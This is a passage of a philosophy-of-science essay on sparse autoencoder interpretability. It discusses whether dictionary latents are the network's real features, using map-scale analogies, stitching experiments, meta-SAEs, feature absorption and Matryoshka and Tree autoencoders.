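Dalili and Mahdavi's own method fits this realist reply. Their autoencoder replaces single latents with groups of directions, and sparsity limits only the number of active groups. They proved that for one isolated feature whose vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses a single group that spans the feature's subspace. On GPT-2, they trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. Using one group's activity to predict which member of a family appeared in the text, such as which weekday, they were right 86.2% of the time, against 68.9% with up to six latents from the best ordinary autoencoder. A letter's main latents also missed words beginning with that letter less often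 (8.7% of the time, down from 21.4%). Reconstruction was slightly worse, and short descriptions predicted the activity of groups less well than that of ordinary latents.

Counting remains a problem with larger units. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's six-dimensional space. Whether that is one feature for calendar time or four separate features is the same question that base64 raised, but at the level of groups. The researchers also chose the size of the groups. When they reduced it from six directions to two, the average absorption score for ten concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%. A perspectival realist can therefore argue that the number of curves also depends on a choice, although there is much less evidence for this than for the same claim about the number of pieces.

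Allowing more active latents does not always make a feature whole, although Peng and colleagues' latent for "a" recovered that way. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 latents on mixtures of known curves and surfaces. With very few active latents, the dictionaries broke the shapes into fragments. With about four, a small fixed group of latents often covered a whole shape. With more, many redundant latents responded to each point, which they call *dilution*. Goodfire reports seeing dilution in dictionaries for real models too. Bhalla and colleagues leave open whether the curves in real models are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

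### Flat atoms that trace a curve

Defenders of atomic features explain the rings by atoms whose activity overlaps. In Peng and colleagues' example, a date in late January might activate a "January" atom strongly and a "February" atom weakly, with the balance shifting as the date advances. The atoms' activities would then change gradually and return to their starting values after a year. Peng and colleagues obtained a similar result for 374 strong colours from the activity of eight latents, most of which also responded to texts and paintings in the matching colour.

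This shows that a ring is compatible with atoms, but a divided circle would produce the same overlapping activity. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and filtered the colours after looking at the data. Every date in their test contained the name of its month, so the twelve latents may reflect the twelve month names.

The explanations differ about the atoms' directions. Peng and colleagues' inequality allows at most two atoms in any one plane if two or more can be active, because three directions in a plane can always cancel. On that explanation, the twelve month atoms must spread over many dimensions, and the ring is only the most visible part of a more complicated shape. If the atoms are instead pieces of a flat circle, all twelve lie in one plane.

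Dalili and Mahdavi measured something close to this in published dictionaries. They grouped latents with similar directions and divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions that account for 80% of their variation. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Latents that differ in independent directions would give a ratio between about 1.25 and 1.5, so the clusters contain some redundancy. Twelve latents in a plane would give at least 6, but four could give as little as 2. The medians could therefore come from small flat clusters or from larger clusters whose latents differ in mostly independent directions.

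### An experiment that could decide

A better test would follow one curve through many dictionaries. Months and days are poor choices because their names already divide the text into twelve or seven groups. Temperature, age and hue vary more continuously. Researchers could train autoencoders on the same layer of a language model at many widths, combine each width with several limits on the number of active latents, and repeat every setting from different random starting points. They would also need a parallel set trained with an L1 penalty. For each dictionary, they would count the latents that respond along the curve and measure how much of the curve each covers.

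If the curve consists of atoms, the count should level off once enough latents can be active, the borders between stretches should fall in the same places across runs, and neighbouring latents should not become more parallel as width grows. If the dictionary is dividing a continuous curve, the count should keep rising, the borders should move between runs, and the cosines between neighbours should approach 1. If the count levels off under a TopK limit but keeps rising under an L1 penalty, that would suggest that whether splitting ends depends on the training objective.

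One existing measurement favours the view that splitting ends in atoms. Among the Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. But spellings are separate categories rather than points on a curve, and the wider dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents.

Counting latents would not show what the model uses, so the experiment also needs an intervention. Researchers could move an activation vector a short way along the curve, within a stretch where one latent is active and its neighbours are not. If the model's answers about temperature changed steadily as the vector moved, the model would be using differences in position that the latent does not distinguish. The latent would then not be one of the model's own units, even if splitting had stopped.

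## How far dictionary width resembles the scale of a map

Even if features keep splitting however wide the dictionary gets, a narrow dictionary need not be wrong. A road atlas omits most streets, and a surveyor could always draw a more detailed map, but that doesn't make the atlas false. Perspectival realists can use this comparison to explain how dictionaries of several widths could all describe one network. How much it helps them depends on how closely widening a dictionary resembles changing the scale of a map.

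### What philosophers take from maps

Giere relied on maps as well as colour vision. According to *Models and perspectives on stage* (Brown, 2009), Giere held that people's purposes affect which features a representation includes and which conventions they use to read it. Maps are also unavoidably incomplete, and Cat, in *Understanding Perspectivism*, identifies this as a source of Giere's view that there are always several perspectives.

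Winther's *Models and Maps* shows that the comparison is older than Giere. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1953 that a mapmaker has to choose a scale, a projection and a system of signs before starting work. He thought these choices do not falsify the map, because there would be no map without them. In 2001, Philip Kitcher argued that a map can be exactly right, once we know what it is meant to show and how to read it. The London Underground map is exactly right in this sense, although the colours of its lines do not show the colours of the tunnels.

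Some philosophers distrust the analogy. *Maps, models, and representation* calls it "suggestive at best" unless someone explains how maps represent. Karl Popper objected that maps only describe, whereas theories also support arguments and explanations. His objection hardly applies to sparse dictionaries, which describe activation vectors but do not by themselves explain how the network uses them.

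Giere noted that two projections of the globe can give different areas for the same continent, which makes the maps incompatible. Brown replies that Mercator designed his projection for navigation, while Robinson designed his to show the sizes and shapes of continents better. On Brown's view, the two maps conflict only if we use both for the same purpose. Maps that differ only in scale need no such defence. So if width is like scale, narrow and wide dictionaries are compatible whatever anyone uses them for, but if it is more like projection, a perspectival realist has to appeal to purposes to reconcile them.

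Maps of one region at different scales normally meet five conditions:

- They share coordinates, so a reader can find a point from one map on the other.
- They nest. Each object on the coarse map simplifies a group of objects on the fine one, and each fine object belongs to only one such group.
- The coarse map omits things without showing anything false.
- Mapmakers have a known procedure for deriving the coarse map from the fine one.
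- No scale is best apart from a purpose.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

The most direct evidence on width comes from Leask and colleagues, who asked whether sparse autoencoders find *canonical* units of analysis. By this they mean a set of units that is unique (it has no equally good alternatives), complete (it includes every feature needed to explain the network) and atomic (none of its members break down into smaller ones).

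They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, using the same sparsity penalty, and doubled the width each time. The table gives five of the eight. They also compared two published dictionaries for Gemma 2, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

| Width | Average number of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
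| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Their method, *stitching*, inserts latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent has added information the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the dictionary now represents the same information twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used their cosine thresholds (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2) as a shortcut, counting latents below the threshold as novel and the rest as reconstruction latents.

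A short calculation shows why a threshold near 0.7 is reasonable. Let the new latent have a direction **v** of length 1, and let its cosine with the closest latent of the narrow dictionary be *c*. If the input is **v** itself, the narrow dictionary can reconstruct the part along its own latent, which leaves a squared error of 1 − *c*². When the new latent adds the whole of **v**, the reconstruction overshoots by the part that was already there, and the squared error becomes *c*². Adding the latent therefore helps if

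$$c^2 < 1 - c^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

If *n* perpendicular latents of the narrow dictionary each have cosine *c* with **v**, the limit falls to $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 0.41 for three latents. The lower threshold for Gemma 2 would make sense if its smaller dictionary typically spread the content of a new latent over about three of its own latents. This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers chose both thresholds by examining the data.

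In the wider of the two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel relative to the narrower one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Added one at a time, 628 of them reduced the error, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents. A latent below the threshold is therefore very likely to add something new, but so are about a third of those above it. Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain most of the novelty, since only 6% of latents were novel between dictionaries of equal width.

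Reconstruction latents have to replace old latents rather than be added alongside them. The researchers linked latents from the two dictionaries if their cosine similarity was above the threshold, and swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. The researchers turned the dictionary of width 768 step by step into one of width 12,288 by first adding the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents.

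### Where the comparison holds

Stitching is possible because dictionaries for the same layer share coordinates, like maps drawn on the same grid. Each latent's direction lies in that layer's activation space, so researchers can move it from one dictionary to another without conversion. The dictionaries' constant offsets were also almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.997.

Omissions that involve no falsehood are harder to assess. The narrow GPT-2 dictionary has no latent for "make sure", but this is an error only if someone reads the list of latents as complete, just as a road atlas is not wrong to leave out a footpath. Nelson Goodman recommended a suitable convention, which is to read a map as claiming that something "is here to be mapped as" a line or a dot, not that it "is nothing more than" a line or a dot.

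Omission can still distort what remains. According to Brandon's review of Giere's *Scientific Perspectivism*, Giere expected this of all models, because whatever a model omits interacts with what it includes, so the model never fits exactly. Dorrell's result about nested features is an example, since a "dog" latent tilts towards labradors if the dictionary has no latent for them. The narrow dictionary is then less detailed and also slightly wrong about a direction it includes. A perspectival realist can call the latent approximately accurate, but she cannot say that the narrow dictionary differs from the wide one only in what it omits.

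### New territory and uneven detail

Enlarging a map of France adds villages but not Spain. Widening a dictionary seems to make both kinds of addition, because it divides old latents and also adds latents on subjects that the narrow dictionary did not cover. The "make sure" latent was not a special case of any latent in the narrow dictionary, and none of those latents would have led a researcher to it. It therefore differs from a village too small to appear on a map, which still lies in a region that the map shows, so a reader knows which part to enlarge. Widening a dictionary is more like issuing a new edition of an atlas that adds whole countries and redraws some of the old ones in more detail.

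Widening a dictionary also adds detail unevenly across subjects. The widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had eleven latents for San Francisco but none for about 40% of the London boroughs. A map of a small region has much the same scale throughout, whereas a dictionary may describe one subject finely, another coarsely and a third not at all. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a dictionary's width how detailed it is on a particular subject.

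### Latents with several parents

Maps of different scales nest because each street lies in one district and each district in one city. Leask and colleagues found latents in wider dictionaries that resembled two or more latents in a narrower one. They interpret these as compositions, such as a "blue square" latent that descends from both "blue" and "square". Similarly, laying a map of parishes over a map of soil types and naming every overlap produces a finer map whose units do not belong to a single hierarchy.

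The 0.7 threshold may make such latents look rarer than they are. The squares of a latent's cosines with mutually perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. With two perpendicular parents at 0.7, the squares already add up to 0.98, so a third perpendicular parent cannot reach the threshold. A latent made equally of three perpendicular parents has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if it contained nothing new. Such mislabeling was probably uncommon in the comparison of the two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, where nearly all the novel latents reduced the error.

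To look for compositions more directly, the researchers trained *meta-SAEs*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the decoder directions of another dictionary instead of activation vectors. They applied one with 2,304 *meta-latents* to the GPT-2 dictionary of width 49,152, with about four meta-latents active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for rugby combined meta-latents for sport, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others. The latent for the Android operating system combined those for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

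The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked it to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents therefore contain a good deal of information about the latents they are active for, though the test was fairly easy because the four alternatives were chosen at random.

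The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining 45% may be specific to Einstein, so Goodman's distinction applies too. We can describe the Einstein latent as a combination of "scientist", "famous" and "German" without claiming it is nothing more. If the network had a separate feature for Einstein, and the dictionary mixed it with a general feature for scientists, a meta-SAE would find a similar combination. The result is good evidence that the latent is not atomic, but it does not show that the network lacks an atomic feature for Einstein.

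It also makes the distinction between novel and reconstruction latents less clear. Suppose four perpendicular meta-latents contributed equally to the 55% of a latent that the meta-SAE can explain. Each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with the latent. If a narrower dictionary contained those four directions, the latent would still count as novel under the 0.7 threshold, even though together they explain more than half of it.

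Leask and colleagues treat the latents of wide dictionaries as wholes and those of narrow ones as their possible parts. Peng and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, approximating the Transformers latent of a narrow dictionary with latents from a much wider one. An approximate decomposition therefore cannot by itself show which dictionary contains the more basic units. Maps do not have this problem, because a city is made up of streets and never the reverse.

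When latents recombine in this way, changing the dictionary's width is more like changing a map's projection than its scale. The six colour and shape latents and the nine combinations both reconstruct every coloured shape, but they divide the same content differently, so it would be contradictory to call both sets the network's basic units. A perspectival realist can avoid the contradiction by saying that each set is useful for a different purpose, as Brown does for the Mercator and Robinson projections, but she can then no longer use the easier defence that the sets differ only in scale.

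### From fine to coarse

Toulmin compared a road map with a detailed survey map on which a mapping agency records everything it wants to record. The agency can derive the road map from the survey map by "selection and simplification", without measuring the roads again. To get a narrower dictionary, interpretability researchers usually have to do the equivalent of a new survey. They train another autoencoder on the activation vectors, and then have to find out how the new dictionary relates to the wider one.

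Physics has a more explicit procedure, called *renormalisation*. Physicists average out details finer than a chosen resolution, then adjust the remaining quantities so that the coarser theory still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to develop similar methods for neural networks. They see a resemblance between renormalisation and the splitting of a "scientist" latent into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But they class dictionary size with settings such as the learning rate, rather than treating it as a direction along which to simplify a network. They think researchers still have to find the network's natural scale, which is probably a combination of several quantities.

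Meta-SAEs are the closest thing to Toulmin's procedure in the work of Leask and colleagues. The meta-SAE was trained only on the directions of the wide dictionary, not on activation vectors, but many of its meta-latents closely resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of width 3,072. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Something like selection and simplification therefore works for directions, although the match is approximate and the procedure doesn't determine which inputs should activate the coarse latents. Matryoshka autoencoders guarantee a kind of nesting, but only because they are designed to train narrow dictionaries as parts of wider ones.

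How fine a dictionary is also depends on how many latents can be active at once. With only one active at a time, the coloured shapes need nine latents instead of six, and Peng and colleagues restored a general latent at a fixed width by allowing more latents to be active. Two dictionaries of equal width can therefore differ in how fine they are. In the GPT-2 experiments, the width increased 128-fold while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44, so the results show the effect of width only at nearly constant sparsity.

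### Whether the choice of width is subjective

Leask and colleagues also tested how useful the different widths were. For eight datasets, they trained a simple classifier to predict something about a text, such as its language or whether a product review was positive, from the activity of a single latent. Width had no consistent effect on accuracy across the datasets. On two datasets, they removed the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether this impaired the classifier for that category without impairing those for other categories. The results generally became worse as width increased, though not at every step. No width in this range was best for every task, and in this respect width resembles the scale of a map.

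They conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of atomic features and that the choice of width is subjective, so they advise choosing it by task.

"Subjective" is too strong a word for what they found, because once a researcher has chosen her task, she can measure which dictionary does it best. Kitcher similarly holds that a person's interests determine what a map should show, but not whether it shows it correctly. In a reply to Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, he rejects the ideal of a complete account of nature but still holds that all accurate maps are consistent with each other. A perspectival realist about features needs both of these claims. The second doesn't guarantee that existing dictionaries are consistent with each other, however, because Kitcher also expects scientists at any given time to accept some representations that conflict.

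Someone who believes in a true list of features can reply that the GPT-2 dictionaries were too narrow to contain it. The widest had 98,304 latents, compared with about 34 million in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. The last doubling of width still reduced reconstruction error by about 6%, compared with 18% for the first. If the true list is long, a narrow dictionary will be incomplete, so the novel latents are not evidence against it.

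This reply is less convincing for Einstein, because that latent came from one of the wider dictionaries. If the sparsity penalty favors compositions, widening the dictionary without weakening the penalty makes room for more of them. A better reply is that the dictionaries were too sparse. All of them allowed only about 40 latents to be active on a typical token, and a composed latent takes up one of those places where separate latents would take up several. This reply is plausible because Peng and colleagues managed to restore a general latent, although they studied embedding models and did not use meta-SAEs.

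To test whether the sparsity penalty causes this composition, researchers could train several dictionaries of width 49,152 with increasing numbers of active latents and apply the same meta-SAE procedure to each. If the Einstein latent lost its "scientist" and "famous" parts while separate latents for them became active on the same texts, the sparsity penalty would have caused the composition. If it kept those parts however many latents could be active, the case against atomic latents would be much stronger.

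The evidence against uniqueness is weaker than the evidence against the other two properties. In the comparison of dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a close match in the other dictionary, which is some evidence for a unique list, at least for a given width and penalty. Peng and colleagues found matches for only 54.5% when they retrained a dictionary of width 32,768, but they required one-to-one pairs and studied a different model.

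The variation between tasks does not settle the matter either, because different widths could suit different tasks even if a complete list of atomic features existed. In Toulmin's example, the agency derives road maps from a fundamental map. Drivers prefer the road maps, but this is no reason to doubt that the fundamental map exists. To rule out a privileged dictionary, a perspectival realist would have to show that no list of features could play the role of the fundamental map, and comparing existing dictionaries' performance on a few tasks cannot show that.

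## Whether feature absorption is a partial view or an error

Feature absorption looks more like an error than a partial view. A latent that is active on nearly every word beginning with S, but not on "short", seems to represent "short" falsely, not just roughly. Similarly, a road atlas can leave out every footpath without being wrong, but if it leaves out a single motorway, drivers will wrongly conclude that there is no motorway there. If absorption is an error of this kind, a perspectival realist cannot defend it by pointing out that every dictionary is selective.

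### How a latent comes to skip "short"

Chanin and colleagues explain absorption with two features. One has the direction **s** and is present in the activation vector of every word that begins with S. The other has the direction **t** and is present only for the word "short". The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If we ignore everything else about the words, the vector for "sun" is **s** and the vector for "short" is **s** + **t**.

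The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both are active on "short". But the dictionary can also move some share δ of the S direction into the "short" latent, and make the S latent respond less when **t** is present:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | **s** − δ**t** | **s** |
| "short" | **t** | **t** + δ**s** |

On "short", the S latent now has an activity of 1 − δ and the "short" latent has an activity of 1. The reconstruction is still exact:

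$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s} + (\mathbf{t}+\delta\,\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$$

On "sun", only the S latent is active, and the reconstruction is exact there too. If a share *p* of inputs is the word "short" and a share *q* is other S-words, the average total activity is

$$p\,(2-\delta) + q$$

This total falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1 the S latent is off whenever the word is "short", so the dictionary uses one active latent for that word instead of two. The penalty in this proof omits the length of the decoder direction, but the total also falls with that factor included, as Dorrell's calculation for "dog" and "labrador" showed. The reconstruction error is zero for every δ, so an analyst cannot use it to detect absorption.

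Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with four features and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, absorption affected the latents for that pair but not the other two. Absorption also appeared in a larger example that used a TopK-style limit instead of an L1 penalty.

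The gap is sometimes partial. When the strength of the general feature varied a little, its latent stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, at 0.22 instead of 1. It turned off only when the general feature was weaker than usual. When the specific feature occurred alone in 5% of cases, the general latent's activity fell only to 0.67.

### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in real dictionaries, researchers need a general feature whose correct cases they already know. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with several words, each followed by its first letter, and then a final word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation vector at that final word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the other 20%. They treated the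 probes as the ground truth about which direction carries each letter.

They then examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the same model, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. For each letter they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. No dictionary's latents matched the probes. Latents in sparser dictionaries rarely activated on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those in less sparse dictionaries did the opposite.

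Latent 6510, in a dictionary for layer 3, looked like a good detector of S-words. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But it was not active on "short". Latent 1085 was active instead, as it was on "SHORT" and other variants. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other S-words, so it supplied about as much of the S direction for "short" as latent 6510 did for those words.

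The researchers then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the others. They added back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latent changed. On "short", removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they deleted the S direction from latent 1085, removing the rest of it no longer had this effect. The model therefore used the S direction inside the "short" latent to spell the word.

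The *absorption rate* turns this case into a measurement. For each letter, the researchers first find the latent or latents that together detect it, so that an ordinary split does not count as absorption. They then collect the words that all these latents miss but the probe gets right. A word counts as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect on the answer than any other, and if its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is

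$$\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words beginning with the letter that the probe identifies}}$$

This measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, though they report that a range of other values works about as well.

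They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with width and sparsity. Peng and colleagues saw a general latent recover in their widest dictionary, but that dictionary allowed more latents to be active, so the two results need not conflict. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also links high absorption to having few active latents, using scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

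### A criterion for distortion

A latent is a number that is sometimes above zero, and it is neither true nor false. Only a description of it can be right or wrong, such as "active on words that begin with S". Any such description has a grain, meaning the inputs it covers and the distinctions it draws among them. This suggests a way to separate a partial view from a distortion, which is to ask whether the description predicts correctly within its own grain. Two conditions make the idea precise:

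1. An analyst who fixes the description in advance can use it to predict when the latent will be active on new inputs.
2. The network draws the same line as the description, according to a test that does not rely on the dictionary.

The first condition is close to how Chanin and colleagues use "interpretable". They apply the term only to latents that behave as they appear to when someone inspects their activity. The second condition comes from realism, since a description might predict a latent perfectly and still be only about the dictionary.

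A dictionary that only leaves out detail gives a partial view and is not in error. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent that is active on all words starting with S, and no latent for "short". The description "starts with S" is true of "short". It leaves out what distinguishes "short" from "sun", but a description of a word's first letter doesn't have to include that.

Many splits also pass this test. One Gemma Scope dictionary has two latents for tokens that start with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. An analyst who sees only the lowercase latent might label it "starts with L" and be wrong about "Louise". She could find the right label by looking more closely at the latent's examples, and that label would also work for words she had not seen. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of split harmless because either one latent or two may be more useful, depending on the context.

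Latent 6510 fails under the description "starts with S". It misses "short", which clearly begins with S, because the dictionary happens to have another latent for that word. Nothing in the description would lead an analyst to expect this. Every detector makes mistakes, including the probes, but this error differs from a random miss on a doubtful case.

The word "absorption" can also refer to different things. *HiPACE* (2026) distinguishes whether a dictionary has any latent aligned with the general feature from whether the latents for a concept are active on all of its members. A dictionary with no general latent is incomplete, like a map with no footpaths, but an analyst who trusts a general latent that is inactive on some members will draw false conclusions. By the criterion proposed here, only the second problem is a distortion, and Chanin and colleagues' rate measures that problem.

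### Changing the label

A defender of latent 6510 can change its description to "starts with S, except 'short'", which removes the false answer. This is a weak defence if the exceptions are only listed after the fact, because the list predicts nothing about untested words. A rule might replace the list, such as "words beginning with S for which no other latent supplies the S direction". Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder directions might help detect absorption. If that works, an analyst could infer the exceptions from the dictionary's weights, and the new description would predict the latent's activity quite well.

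It would still fail the second condition. The S probe classifies "short" correctly, so the word's activation vector contains the S direction, as the vectors of other S-words do. A probe alone cannot show that the model uses that direction, but in the intervention on latent 1085, deleting the S direction removed the latent's effect on spelling, which is evidence that the model does use it for "short". As far as these tests can show, the model treats "short" like any other word that begins with S, and the exception exists only in the dictionary.

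Another sign is that the exceptions change while the network stays the same. Chanin and colleagues found that which letters were absorbed varied widely between dictionaries. In Peng and colleagues' work, the latent for "a" failed to fire on most words beginning with "ab" at one width but fired on nearly all of them at another. If the exceptions marked a boundary in the network, they would not change when someone trained a new dictionary.

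The evidence is limited because the detailed intervention covers one word in one dictionary, the broader measurement relies on thresholds, and both use prompts that ask for first letters. The model might treat "short" differently in ordinary text, where spelling rarely matters, and the relabelled description might then match something real. Researchers could test this by repeating the intervention on a task that depends less directly on spelling, such as continuing an alliterative sentence.

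A perspectival realist has a better reply than relabelling. The dictionary as a whole represents "short" correctly, because its latents' contributions add up to the correct vector, including the correct amount of the S direction. The error arises when an analyst reads latents one at a time and assumes that a feature is absent because its latent is inactive. She could instead add up all the active latents' contributions along the S direction. This works for a dictionary with absorption, but only if she already knows the S direction. Researchers train dictionaries largely to find such directions without knowing what to look for, and this method loses that advantage.

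Absorption also matters in practice. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a wrong first letter by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. In the best dictionaries this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the failures, since turning off the main latent does nothing if a different latent represents the letter. The risk is greater for a latent that seems to detect deception. An analyst who relied on it would miss any cases that more specific latents had absorbed.

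Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using labels. They showed a language model texts on which a latent was active and asked it to write similar ones. A latent's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts on which it is active. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 at about one million. In one dictionary, 82 of 1,347 latents that scored well on a standard interpretability test were active on at most half of the new texts.

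Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. A better label is therefore unlikely to explain the failures of most of these latents, because people cannot see how the failed texts differ. A defender can still reply that a network may respond to differences that people miss. The method also excludes latents that are too rare or that need a long context, which make up about half of all latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the averages describe the simpler ones. Low sensitivity can also have causes other than absorption.

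### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

If the objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first *m* of them must reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest. Apart from a term to revive dead latents, the objective adds up the errors at every size in a chosen list *M*:

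$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}\|^2$$

The "short" example shows why this helps. Suppose the S latent belongs to an inner dictionary and the "short" latent belongs only to the outer one. The inner dictionary cannot reconstruct **t**, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the S latent also turns off on "short", the inner dictionary misses **s** as well, and the error rises to 2. The outer dictionary's reconstruction is exact either way. Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now increases the reconstruction error. If both latents belong to the same inner dictionary, however, no term in the objective includes one without the other, and the old incentive returns.

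The researchers trained such a dictionary, with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with a BatchTopK autoencoder, which fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of the exact number. The comparison used about 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
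| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The reduction is large and accuracy drops only slightly, though training took about 50% longer. In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the latent for female words no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a specific latent for "Lily" and a general one that also responded to the name.

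How much absorption remains depends on the design. When Bussmann and colleagues used three nested sizes instead of five, or gave more weight to the error of the full dictionary, absorption increased and some measures of accuracy improved. With ten sizes, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but accuracy and interpretability were worse. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) omits the nesting and instead disrupts patterns of words that occur together in the training text, which also reduced absorption on two models.

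Nesting can introduce a distortion of its own. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines a synthetic case with one general feature, three special cases that each occur only with it, and an inner dictionary with a single latent. Training started from the correct directions, so any later movement would show the effect of the objective. Suppose each special case is present in 15% of the inputs that contain the general feature. A calculation then shows that the single direction that minimizes the inner dictionary's error contains about 0.17 parts of each special case for every part of the general feature. Its cosine with the correct direction is 0.96. The inner latent may therefore be active on the right inputs but point in a slightly wrong direction, which matters more for interventions than for detection.

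### Latents arranged in a tree

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each latent outside the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when that parent is active. If the "short" latent is a child of the S latent, full absorption is therefore impossible for that pair. Full absorption remains possible if training assigns "short" to another parent. The objective also requires each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the activation vector, and training periodically moves inactive latents to parents that need more children.

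On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, this method had much less absorption than an ordinary TopK autoencoder and about as little as a Matryoshka one. It also reconstructed the activations better than either, but it left more latents dead than the other methods did.

Cao and colleagues also show that a child need not be a special case of its parent, even if it is never active without it. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Judged by activity alone, the political latent would be a child of the time latent. They therefore also train a probe to detect the inputs on which the child is active, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be similar to the probe's. This pair fails because the time latent's direction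 has little similarity to the probe's.

This example is the reverse of absorption, because a time latent that is active on "Republican" gives a false positive, whereas an S latent that skips "short" gives a false negative. An analyst who repairs the gaps in general latents therefore also has to check that she has not made them too broad.

### What a repaired latent implies for realism

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and similar faults are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits. A realist can welcome this conclusion, just as astronomers can correct a flaw in a telescope's mirror without doubting that stars exist independently of the telescope. If the model represents first letters in a general way, a better objective should make that easier to see.

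The training objectives of Matryoshka and Tree autoencoders reward broad latents whether or not the network has broad features, so a hierarchy in the dictionary is weak evidence of one in the network. The absorption score is stronger evidence because it compares latents with a probe for letters, which researchers train without any dictionary, and the Matryoshka objective doesn't refer to letters. The fall in this score from 0.49 to 0.05 is therefore progress towards an independent standard.

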